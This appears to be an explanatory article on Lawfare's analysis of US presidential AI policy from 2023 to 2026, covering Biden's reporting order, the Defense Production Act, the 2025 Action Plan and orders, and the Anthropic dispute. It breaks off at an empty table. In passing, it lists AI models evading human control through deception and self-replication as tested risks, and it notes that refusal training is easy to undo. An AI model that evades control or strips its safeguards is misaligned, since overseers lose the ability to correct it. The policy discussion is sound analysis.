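# Lawfare on US presidential AI policy: the executive orders, the AI Action Plan and their legal basis, 2023 to 2026

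## What Lawfare is and what a president can order

Lawfare is an American online publication about law and national security. Since October 2023 its writers have followed presidential policy on artificial intelligence, examining which legal power the president relied on for each action and whether that power was sufficient. Presidents Biden and Trump set much of that policy through executive action, without new legislation from Congress. The legal basis therefore matters to companies, which have to work out whether a demand from Washington is binding or only a request.

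### The publication and its writers

Law professors Robert Chesney and Jack Goldsmith launched Lawfare as a blog on 1 September 2010 with Benjamin Wittes, who is now its editor in chief and a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *September 11 and the History of Lawfare* (2021), the three founders recall that the big legal questions left by the 2001 attacks still seemed open after years of court decisions and policymaking, and that the blog began with those questions. Its later interest in AI is related to that early work, because presidents have mostly turned to national security statutes to govern AI companies.

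The non-profit Lawfare Institute publishes Lawfare in cooperation with Brookings, and it is free to read. Lawfare describes its analysis as non-partisan and written to be useful to "policymakers and practitioners", though open to anyone. Its contributors include serving and former officials, practicing lawyers, academics and journalists, and quite a few have worked in the offices they write about.

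When a major order or policy document comes out, Lawfare often posts it with a short summary. Legal analysis follows in signed articles, some within days and some months later. Lawfare also has podcasts, including *Scaling Laws*, which it makes with the University of Texas School of Law and which is wholly about AI. Older programs such as *Rational Security* discuss AI when it is in the week's news. Contributors and podcast guests express their own views, not a Lawfare editorial line.

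Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein appear repeatedly in Lawfare's AI coverage. Frazier is a senior editor at Lawfare and the AI Innovation and Law Fellow at the University of Texas School of Law. Rozenshtein wrote in 2026 about the government's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and he now works for Anthropic.

Rozenshtein was a lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division from 2014 to 2017, according to Brookings, and later became a tenured associate professor at the University of Minnesota Law School and Lawfare's research director. His current Lawfare biography, *Alan Z. Rozenshtein*, lists him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic, on leave from Minnesota. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization where he is an affiliate, lists the same job and leave in *Prof Alan Z. Rozenshtein*, and also lists him as a contributing editor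 at Lawfare. Neither biography includes his start date at Anthropic.

The order of events has to come from how people introduced Alan Rozenshtein at the time. His article on what the Defense Production Act could and could not do to Anthropic appeared in February 2026. In *Lawfare Live* on 2 March, Wittes and Rozenshtein (2026) discussed the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the announcement introduced Rozenshtein as Lawfare's research director. Eight days later, University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by Rolling Stone and Reuters* (2026) presented him as the school's own professor commenting on the dispute. He was again introduced as Lawfare's research director in the 18 June episode of *Rational Security*, in which Anderson, Curlee and colleagues (2026) discussed new export controls on an Anthropic model.

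Rozenshtein most likely moved to Anthropic after mid-June 2026 and before November, when his new biography was in place, so the move came after his February article and spring commentary. The Anthropic biography also appears beneath the March and June announcements, but Lawfare's website appears to attach an author's current biography to all of that author's work, however old. If he had already moved by then, Lawfare's editor in chief interviewed an Anthropic employee about Anthropic's legal troubles and introduced him only as a colleague, which is hard to believe. These dates are an inference from job titles, and a dated announcement could overturn it. Anything he has published on AI policy since the move comes from an employee of a company with a large stake in that policy.

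### What an executive order can do alone

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The Constitution puts the president at the head of that branch, so the president can tell a department to study a risk, write guidance, appoint an official responsible for AI, or start drafting a regulation under a power the department already has. None of these steps requires a new vote in Congress or places a duty on anyone outside the government.

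Such instructions affect private business most through government purchasing. The government buys a great deal of software, and the president can direct agencies to buy only AI systems that meet certain terms. A company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 gives the president authority over procurement policy in the interest of economy and efficiency, and courts enforce the act's limits. In 2022, federal appeals courts kept in force injunctions, for the states that had sued, against President Biden's vaccine requirement for federal contractors' employees.

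The president can command a company that is not selling to the government only by using a power that Congress has granted by statute or, in rare cases, one that comes from the Constitution itself. Such commands include requiring an AI developer to file reports, accept a contract it has refused, or keep a product from foreign customers. Spending requires an appropriation. An executive order also cannot displace state law merely by declaring a national policy. Federal displacement of state law, called preemption, generally comes from a statute or from a regulation that a statute authorizes.

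The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, from 1952. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the usual test. Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, weakest when the action goes against Congress's expressed will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent.

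The legal argument over an AI order is usually about the statute it cites. An order that cites no statute can still bind agencies, but a private company can generally ignore it. If the order does cite one, the dispute is over whether the statute's words cover what the president wants. When the statute is old and the technology is new, challengers can also invoke the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that the executive needs clear authorization from Congress to claim powers of vast economic or political significance. How far that rule applies to national security powers is disputed.

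A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, without a vote, notice period or statement of reasons. President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on the first day of his second term. Some results of an order outlast it. A regulation that an agency adopted after public notice and comment stays in force until the agency repeals it through a similar procedure, and signed contracts and finished reports also remain. But an unfinished rule or a standing instruction to agencies can end the same day. The statute behind an order also survives, and the next president can use it for a quite different purpose. The Defense Production Act is the clearest example in AI policy.

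### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, early in the Korean War, to turn civilian industry toward military needs. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the original act had seven titles, and in 1953 Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII. It let the others expire, including the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, and settle labor disputes. Truman could have tried the requisition power in the 1952 steel dispute, but his lawyers told the Supreme Court that its procedure was too slow for the crisis.

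Title I, the compulsory part, lets the president require a company to perform a contract that serves national defense before its other contracts. If a factory has promised the same machine parts to the Navy and to a carmaker, and the Navy's contract carries a priority rating, the factory must supply the Navy first. To make that priority effective, the president can also require a company to accept such a contract if the company is able to perform it. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who gets them and on what conditions.

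Under the statute, these powers do not extend to employment contracts. The president can use them to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without significantly disrupting that market. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress had factories and raw materials in mind, so it is not obvious how Title I applies to a company whose product is an AI model, or whether the government could use it to change the conditions on which the company offers that model. The Defense Department's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 made these questions practical.

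Title VII contains general provisions, including one that lets the president require reports and records from companies, by regulation or subpoena, where they are needed to administer the act. This includes studies of whether American industry can support national defense. On its face, the provision lets the president find out what a company is doing but not forbid it. Biden's 2023 order used it to require reports from developers of the largest AI models. Title III, the remaining part, provides for loans, purchases and other incentives to expand production. CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* that the Trump administration turned to DPA funding in October 2026 to try to raise fuel output.

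How far these powers reach depends on the definition of "national defense", which Congress has broadened over the decades. Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* lists the broader definition among the main changes to the act and notes that it widened the purposes for which presidents may use it. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* lists the COVID-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine, clean energy and mineral production among recent presidents' uses of the act. Supporters of applying the DPA to AI can point to that record, but a broader purpose does not expand what Title I or Title VII lets a president demand.

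The act also expires unless Congress renews it, and lately Congress has done so for months at a time. The powers lapsed from October to November 2025. They came back with an expiry date of 30 January 2026, which the annual defense authorization act of December 2025 moved to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress then extended the act by about ten weeks, to 11 December 2026, through section 2004 of a stopgap spending bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The text before the House on 1 September included the same section (Congressional Record, 2026). The House passed the bill that day by 370 votes to 48, and the president signed it on 2 September, as Smith (2026) reported in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*.

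As of 5 December 2026, the DPA is in force, but that extension expires in six days. Government funding expires on the same date, and Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) predicted a renewed fight in December over full-year spending bills or another stopgap. Either could also extend the DPA again. A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act for five years and amend it.

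A few provisions of the Defense Production Act are permanent and would survive a lapse, including the one behind the government's review of foreign investments. During a lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority ratings or add ratings to existing contracts that lack them. Work under existing rated contracts continues, and agencies can arguably place new orders under some of them. A threat to use Title I to compel an AI company with no rated contract would have little legal backing until Congress acted.

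### Two statutes on foreign dealings

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block or regulate many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. IEEPA is the usual basis for economic sanctions.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch, mainly the Commerce Department, standing authority to require licenses for exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The president does not need to declare an emergency first. The act also covers the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so export rules can affect an American company's own offices.

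### The actions covered

The Defense and Commerce departments, not the president, took some of the 2026 actions below, using executive branch powers.

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which calls for a new AI action plan.
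- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes the AI Action Plan, and Trump signs orders on data centers, AI exports and federal purchases of AI.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an order directing agencies to challenge and discourage state AI laws.
- **February 2026:** The Defense Department threatens to use the DPA against Anthropic.
- **By 2 March 2026:** The Defense Department designates Anthropic a supply chain risk.
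- **June 2026:** Trump signs an order on voluntary government review of covered frontier models before release.
- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department uses export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models.

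## Biden's 2023 order and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of the order gives instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also required private companies to report to the government on their largest AI models and computing clusters. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) for the requirements on developers and cluster owners, and on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for those on cloud providers with foreign customers.

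Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) summarized the whole order for Lawfare in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. Outside section 4.2, Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's technical standards body, to write guidelines for safe AI development. Other agencies had to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure and weapons development, study how to label AI-generated content, and consult the public on models that anyone can download. Other sections covered visas for AI specialists, competition, workers, discrimination, consumer protection, privacy and diplomacy. Agencies also had to appoint chief AI officers and follow minimum risk practices in their own use of AI. Axios' *What's next for the AI executive order* (2024) noted that the order mostly did not try to regulate the private sector.

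### What developers and cluster owners had to report

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models that are trained on broad data, generally without human labeling, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and work across a wide range of contexts. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

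Safeguards did not exempt a model from the order. Paul Scharre explained why in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a commentary by analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He wrote that training a model to refuse dangerous requests is easy to undo, and that modifying a finished model can cost a few hundred dollars.

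Developers had to report their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to disclose who owned and held a model's weights, the trained values of its parameters, and how they guarded the weights against theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what they had done in response. NIST was to write guidance for those tests, and until it did, developers had to include any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

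The duty to report computing clusters was simpler but applied to more people. Any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its location and computing power, even if nobody was using it to train a model.

Section 4.2 did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Scharre noted that the order did not specify what would happen if officials read a company's test results and found its safety measures inadequate.

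### The thresholds and a worked example

The definition depends on what a model can do, which a developer may not know before training it. Biden therefore set interim computing thresholds, measured in arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications, and told the commerce secretary to replace them and keep the replacements up to date.

| Reportable item | Interim threshold |
| --- | --- |
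| Model in general | Training used more than 10^26 operations |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | Training used more than 10^23 operations |
| Computing cluster | Theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, in a single data center with network links of over 100 gigabits per second |

Engineers commonly estimate the training compute of a language model as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

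Take an illustrative model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is a little over a third of the general threshold, so the developer did not have to report the model. A model of the same size would have crossed the threshold at about 42 trillion training tokens. A company planning to train a one-trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would have used about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It would have had to report before training began, because the duty covered planned work. If the 400-billion-parameter model had been trained mainly on genetic sequences, its compute would have been 360 times the biological threshold. The formula is only an approximation, so a developer close to a threshold would have needed a more precise count.

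When Biden signed the order, all existing models probably fell below the general threshold. According to CNAS, officials had intended this. Leaked information suggested that OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, was trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The compute used to train large models was doubling roughly every ten months, a rate that would close a fivefold gap in about two years.

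A cluster at the threshold would take about 39 days to perform 10^26 operations, the general threshold. This assumes 3 × 10^19 useful operations per second, or about 30% of the cluster's theoretical capacity, which data centers typically reach in this kind of work. Tim Fist of CNAS estimated that such a cluster would have needed around 50,000 of the best AI chips of 2023.

### The separate rule for cloud providers

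Foreign developers can rent American computing power instead of buying chips. Biden told the commerce secretary to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large model that could help in malicious cyber activity. Providers would also have to obtain the same reports from foreign resellers of their services and make those resellers verify their customers' identities.

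For this part, Biden relied on IEEPA rather than the DPA's information power, citing a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks declared in 2015. In the message to Congress printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, he wrote that the threat continued and that the new record-keeping duties addressed it. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Executive Order on AI Regarding Commerce* (2023) observed that earlier presidents had used IEEPA similarly against malicious cyber activity. One was Trump, whose order of 19 January 2021 on cloud providers supplied several of the definitions Biden used.

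Under the interim test, a training run was reportable only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster above the capacity threshold. Fist pointed out that a foreign developer could therefore avoid the report by using a smaller cluster for longer.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Within weeks, Republicans in Congress objected to the order's use of the DPA. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said it moved the country toward a "permission based approval process". Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser, replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise", according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). The order's text supports Khan on this point, since section 4.2 gave nobody the power to approve or block a model.

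Other critics accepted that the order only gathered information but argued that the DPA did not allow even that. Chilson (2024), in *Chilson Testimony*, told a House committee that Biden would have been on solid ground if he had kept to the government's own use of AI, but that section 4.2 misused the act. At a House hearing, a member from South Carolina asked what test results had to do with defense production and cited a letter in which 20 state attorneys general told the commerce secretary that the reporting scheme lacked legal authority.

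The most detailed version of the argument came from Ashley Mehra, a Yale law student and a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) conceded that Biden could plausibly rely on the DPA's broad information clause, which lets the president demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the act. But she argued that the link to enforcing or administering the act matters, because the act exists to keep critical goods available for national defense. Presidents had used it against shortages and production problems, and AI was not in short supply. In her view, the reports would mainly help officials design future regulation, and a court might strike down the requirement under the major questions doctrine.

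Part of Mehra's case rests on the wrong passages. To show that the reports served vague social aims, she quotes lines about fraud, bias, lost jobs and content labeling, which come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2, which required the reports, refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and the tests it lists concern weapons, hacking and self-replication. She also thought courts would probably accept an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities as a defense against foreign adversaries. Section 4.2 was already fairly close to that, so much of her disagreement with Biden was about the stated reason for the reports.

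The order's defenders relied on differences between parts of the DPA. Section 4.2 cites the act as a whole, but the Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) concluded that the section "most likely" used Title VII, and the Commerce Department later confirmed this. On that reading, the president did not need an actual shortage, because one purpose of the industry studies that Title VII allows is to find out whether a shortage might develop.

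Lawfare's early coverage paid more attention to the order's policy than to this question. Three days after the signing, *The "Regulatory Cage Match" Edition* of *Rational Security* (Rozenshtein, Jurecic and colleagues, 2023) discussed whether the order was a responsible step or would cage American AI development. In December, *Bill Wright on the AI Executive Order* (Gluck, Wright and Patja, 2023) gave an industry view, including which parts of the order might help smaller companies. Dougall and Ostrowski identified both statutes in January 2024 but did not assess whether either was sufficient.

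A Lawfare article gave the order a closer legal reading in 2026, when the Defense Department threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, probably under Title I, the act's compulsory part. The article treated Biden's order as a precedent that "cuts both ways". The order makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all, but a president's power to ask for information does not include the power to compel anything else. No court had ruled on section 4.2 before Trump revoked the order.

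### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

Commerce began collecting information before issuing a regulation. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September the bureau proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), with comments due by 11 October.

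Under the proposal, a company would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that had notified the bureau and had nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year complying.

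In its proposal, the bureau answered the critics' question about defense production by explaining that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI. It said the government therefore needed to know whether American companies were building advanced models, whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defense work, and what an adversary could do with them. This is a reasonable account of an industry study, but the open-ended questions weakened the bureau's case. Biden's order listed three subjects for developers' reports, and the bureau added a fourth, covering any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. A challenger could have argued that asking such broad questions every quarter, indefinitely, was closer to supervision than to a survey.

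The Biden administration left office without issuing a final version. It also did not finish the cloud providers' rule it had proposed in January 2024.

### The revocation and the review

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked many of Biden's orders, including 14110. He also froze unfinished regulations across the government, which halted both AI rules. The next day, Frazier (2025) wrote in Lawfare's *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* that readers should expect less concern with safeguards and more with growth. He noted that Trump had not revoked an order Biden had issued days earlier on data centers and their energy supply.

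Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set a new policy of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI. It told his advisers to "identify any actions taken pursuant to Executive Order 14110" that conflicted with this policy or stood in its way, as quoted in National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind those actions. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite its memos on how agencies use and buy AI. As Kumayama, Levi and Ridgway reported in *AI* for the law firm Skadden, advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan, which became the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

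### What survived

Work finished under Biden's order mostly survived its revocation. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave NIST's risk guide for generative AI as an example of work that would probably outlast the order.

The position of the AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, was less clear. In *Aram Gavoor on the Trump Administration's AI Pivot* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2025), a Lawfare podcast recorded before Order 14179, Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, thought the institute's foundation had "all but evaporated" and guessed that the administration would shrink or abolish it. ARI expected it to continue in some form, probably under a new name, because Commerce had created it under its own long-standing powers. Commerce did keep it, and in June 2025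 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Gavoor also presumed that Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security had lapsed when the order that commissioned it was revoked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* instead treated the memorandum as one of the actions the administration now had to re-evaluate, a reading that fits the text of Order 14179 better. The budget office replaced its memos somewhat late, in April 2025, and kept the chief AI officers.

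CFR judged that the revocation had little practical effect because agencies had essentially completed the order's tasks. That is true of the one-off reports and guidelines, but developers were supposed to report continuously, and their reporting ended with the 2024 survey and an unfinished rule. The rule would have outlasted the order if it had been finalized. Commerce runs its DPA surveys under a 2012 delegation that the revocation left in place, so it could still send AI developers another mandatory survey for as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

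## The AI Action Plan and the orders of 2025

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which Executive Order 14179 had called for, and Trump signed three orders on AI the same day. The orders deal mainly with what the federal government builds, buys and funds, where a president has fairly broad discretion. A president has much less power over state AI laws, which Trump targeted in a separate order in December.

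### The plan and its legal force

*White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025), published in Lawfare the day the plan appeared, outlines its three pillars. Under innovation, the administration wants to remove regulations that slow AI development and to expand the use of AI. Under infrastructure, it wants a power grid that can keep pace with AI, better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure and stronger safeguards on AI systems. Under international diplomacy and security, it wants to share American AI with allies and counter China's influence. Ford also lists three principles that apply to all three pillars: creating jobs for American workers, keeping AI systems free of ideological bias, and stopping malign actors from stealing American technology.

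None of this is law. The plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies, which can act on them only with powers they already have.

### What Lawfare's guests made of it

In *Rapid Response to the AI Action Plan*, Frazier, Egan and colleagues (2025) went through the plan on *Scaling Laws* within hours of its release. Frazier's guests were Janet Egan of CNAS, Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress (formerly of CNAS), and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. Chilson had told Congress in 2024 that Biden's reporting rules misused the Defense Production Act.

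All four liked much of the plan. Egan noticed that both people worried about AI safety and people who wanted faster development were praising it online. She and Chilson welcomed its attention to putting existing AI to use, and Chilson was relieved that it supported open-source models. Fist liked its plans for measuring what models can do and its support for research organizations that receive one large grant, because he thought scientists spent half their working time applying for ordinary grants. Brandt praised the sections on cybersecurity and incident response but found almost nothing on how the government would help companies protect their models from theft.

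Many of their doubts were about capacity. The plan gives many tasks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, which Fist said had around 20 people, a "shoestring budget" and no formal authorization from Congress. Brandt wondered whether the State Department still had the technical staff for the diplomacy the plan describes. Fist said he would watch whether Trump's orders gave agencies mandatory tasks with deadlines, because without them the specific recommendations were very unlikely to be carried out.

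Fist expected only a moderate effect on data centers. An agency can exempt some kinds of work, such as soil sampling or installing transformers, from environmental review, which saves time on a large project. But he thought the main delays came from the National Environmental Policy Act, which only Congress can change. Egan asked whether executive action would be enough over the next few years, given how often opponents sue. Fist replied that he was "not optimistic overall."

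The plan supports testing models for dangerous abilities, but Brandt found nothing in it about what should happen when a model fails, which was probably its most serious gap. Companies had promised to pause deployment if they lacked sufficient safeguards, but nobody had agreed on which safeguards were sufficient or who would decide. Fist and Egan noted that the plan also left out skilled immigration and copyright, though Chilson observed that a president has few powers over copyright.

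The guests disagreed somewhat about exports. Chilson saw the plan as the exact opposite of Biden's diffusion rule, which had limited chip exports even to many friendly countries. Egan thought strict controls on chips would probably continue while the government promoted American models and applications abroad. Chilson conceded that the recommendations looked more like managed trade than free trade.

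### The "Preventing Woke AI" order

In July, Trump ordered agencies to speed up permitting reviews of large data centers and their power supply, and to make federal land available for them. In a separate order, he directed the Commerce Department to set up a program for selling complete packages of American AI abroad, from chips to applications.

He addressed the third order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, to agencies that buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They may buy only models developed according to two principles:

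- **Truth-seeking:** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

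The order covers only federal purchasing, so a company can sell the government a compliant model and sell the public a very different one. New contracts must include the two principles, and a vendor that breaches them and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time must pay for removing its model. Trump told the White House budget office to allow for technical limitations and to make exceptions for national security systems. He cited no particular statute, and he hardly needed one to direct federal purchasing.

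Rozenshtein, then at Minnesota, judged the "Woke AI" order "likely constitutional" and its principles "normatively reasonable (if imperfectly articulated)" in a Lawfare article. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* excerpted the article. He explained his First Amendment reasoning on *Scaling Laws* while discussing the order's text with Frazier and DiResta in *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025).

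Rozenshtein's argument starts from the rule that the government may have a viewpoint when it speaks, and so may choose products that suit its viewpoint. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning services on the condition that the funded program did not include abortion counseling. But the government may not use its money to control what recipients say elsewhere. Rozenshtein's example was a case about federal AIDS funding, which he recalled as involving a requirement to promote abstinence. The condition the Court struck down in 2013 actually required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, but the same principle applies. He considered the AI order permissible because it does not ask OpenAI, for example, to change anything it sells to other customers.

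The order also encourages vendors to disclose documents such as the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to a chatbot. Compelled disclosure can violate the First Amendment, but under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government can require commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. Rozenshtein thought a system prompt would qualify even if a general law required its disclosure, and that a buyer has an especially good reason to ask for it. He also doubted that a company hoping for federal contracts would sue.

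He may have overstated the disclosure option in concluding that a vendor satisfies the neutrality principle by publishing its system prompt. The order's text lets vendors use disclosure to meet the requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments", which is only one part of that principle. The ban on manipulating responses in favor of "dogmas" has no such exception on its face, so an agency could still object to a model whose instructions were entirely public.

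Rozenshtein liked most of the truth-seeking principle, though he would have removed the word "objectivity", which philosophers have never managed to define. He was more troubled by neutrality, because no engineer can build a model without ideological commitments. Even tolerance and openness to a wide range of views are ideological commitments, though he thought a liberal democracy could reasonably want them in its own software. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher who studies online platforms, agreed. She said researchers can test models for political bias, but designing the test already involves choices about which sources count as authoritative. She thought the best remedy was to show people the instructions behind a model and let them choose.

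Rozenshtein and DiResta both thought the order's structure reflected a political compromise. The opening section denounces DEI, critical race theory and "transgenderism", but the definitions that follow cover neither "DEI" nor "woke", and the operative sections are fairly sober. Rozenshtein guessed, without inside information, that different people had written the two parts. DiResta joked that the second half amounted to "ignore all prior instructions". The guess is plausible, but David Sacks, the White House AI adviser and one of the order's designers, took the opening seriously. When discussing ideological bias, he told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

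The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, expected the order to make companies conform to the administration's ideology. Its *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argued that vague terms would let officials press companies to suppress unwelcome answers on subjects such as climate change or gender. Companies could do so with filters, hidden instructions or selected training data. The changes would also reach ordinary users, so a student asking about climate change might get the same slanted answer as an official at the Environmental Protection Agency.

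Much of the disagreement is about where companies would make their changes. Rozenshtein expected them to adjust system prompts, which are easy to vary between customers. He thought steering a base model would be much harder because its training data amounts to most of the internet. If he is right, the public's version stays the same and the First Amendment objection is much weaker. DiResta was less sure about fine-tuning, the later training in which developers shape a model's values. Training that changed a model shared by all customers would strengthen the Brennan Center's objection.

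The Brennan Center's point about enforcement, which does not depend on the engineering, is that officials could threaten a company's contracts to force a change if its chatbot gave an answer that went viral and offended the administration. Such a threat could violate the First Amendment even if the order itself does not. In 2026 a judge ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, though that dispute did not arise from this order.

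Outside Lawfare, opinion on the law was divided. Brookings' *Trump's Executive Orders Politicize AI* raised serious First Amendment concerns about what it called a largely undefined ideological filter. The free-market think tank R Street considered a constitutional conflict unlikely, but warned in *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* that the loose wording gave "this and future administrations" wide leeway. A later president could keep the order and apply it against a different ideology.

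The budget office issued its purchasing guidance on 11 December 2025, about three weeks late. It mainly requires agencies to obtain from vendors an acceptable use policy, technical documentation on the model, and a way for users to report outputs that breach the principles. This is closer to the disclosure regime Rozenshtein and DiResta hoped for than to an ideological test, although officials still decide what counts as a breach.

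### The case for one national standard

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Three weeks after the vote, the Action Plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding, and limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to evaluate whether state AI laws interfered with the commission's work.

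Frazier predicted that the funding condition would be among the plan's most controversial provisions. Chilson said the condition borrowed language from the Senate's version of the moratorium but was "pretty soft," and that he would have preferred it stronger.

The administration argues that a patchwork of state laws raises costs, especially for start-ups, and slows the United States in its competition with China. A developer usually releases the same model nationwide, so any large state's law can affect the product everywhere. Fist estimated that state legislators introduced around 600 AI bills in 2024 and nearly double that number by mid-2025. He thought some bills were useful but the typical one was probably bad, partly because most legislators have only three or four staff and cannot research where AI is heading. Trump also singled out Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination,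 which he said could force models to produce false results.

These are respectable arguments for a federal statute, but Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, mostly tries to weaken state laws before such a statute exists. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI made this criticism in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), the most thorough legal analysis of the order. *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*, written by a supporter, presented the order as a way to slow the flood of state laws "without overreaching".

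### The tools in the December order

Lawfare's summary, by Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, appeared under a line describing the order as "blocking" state regulation. Her section-by-section account is more accurate than that line. As Bullock explained, the order preempts no state law and does not claim to. Every state AI law remained in force the next morning, and federal officials had the following instructions:

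| Instruction | Who carries it out | Authority claimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
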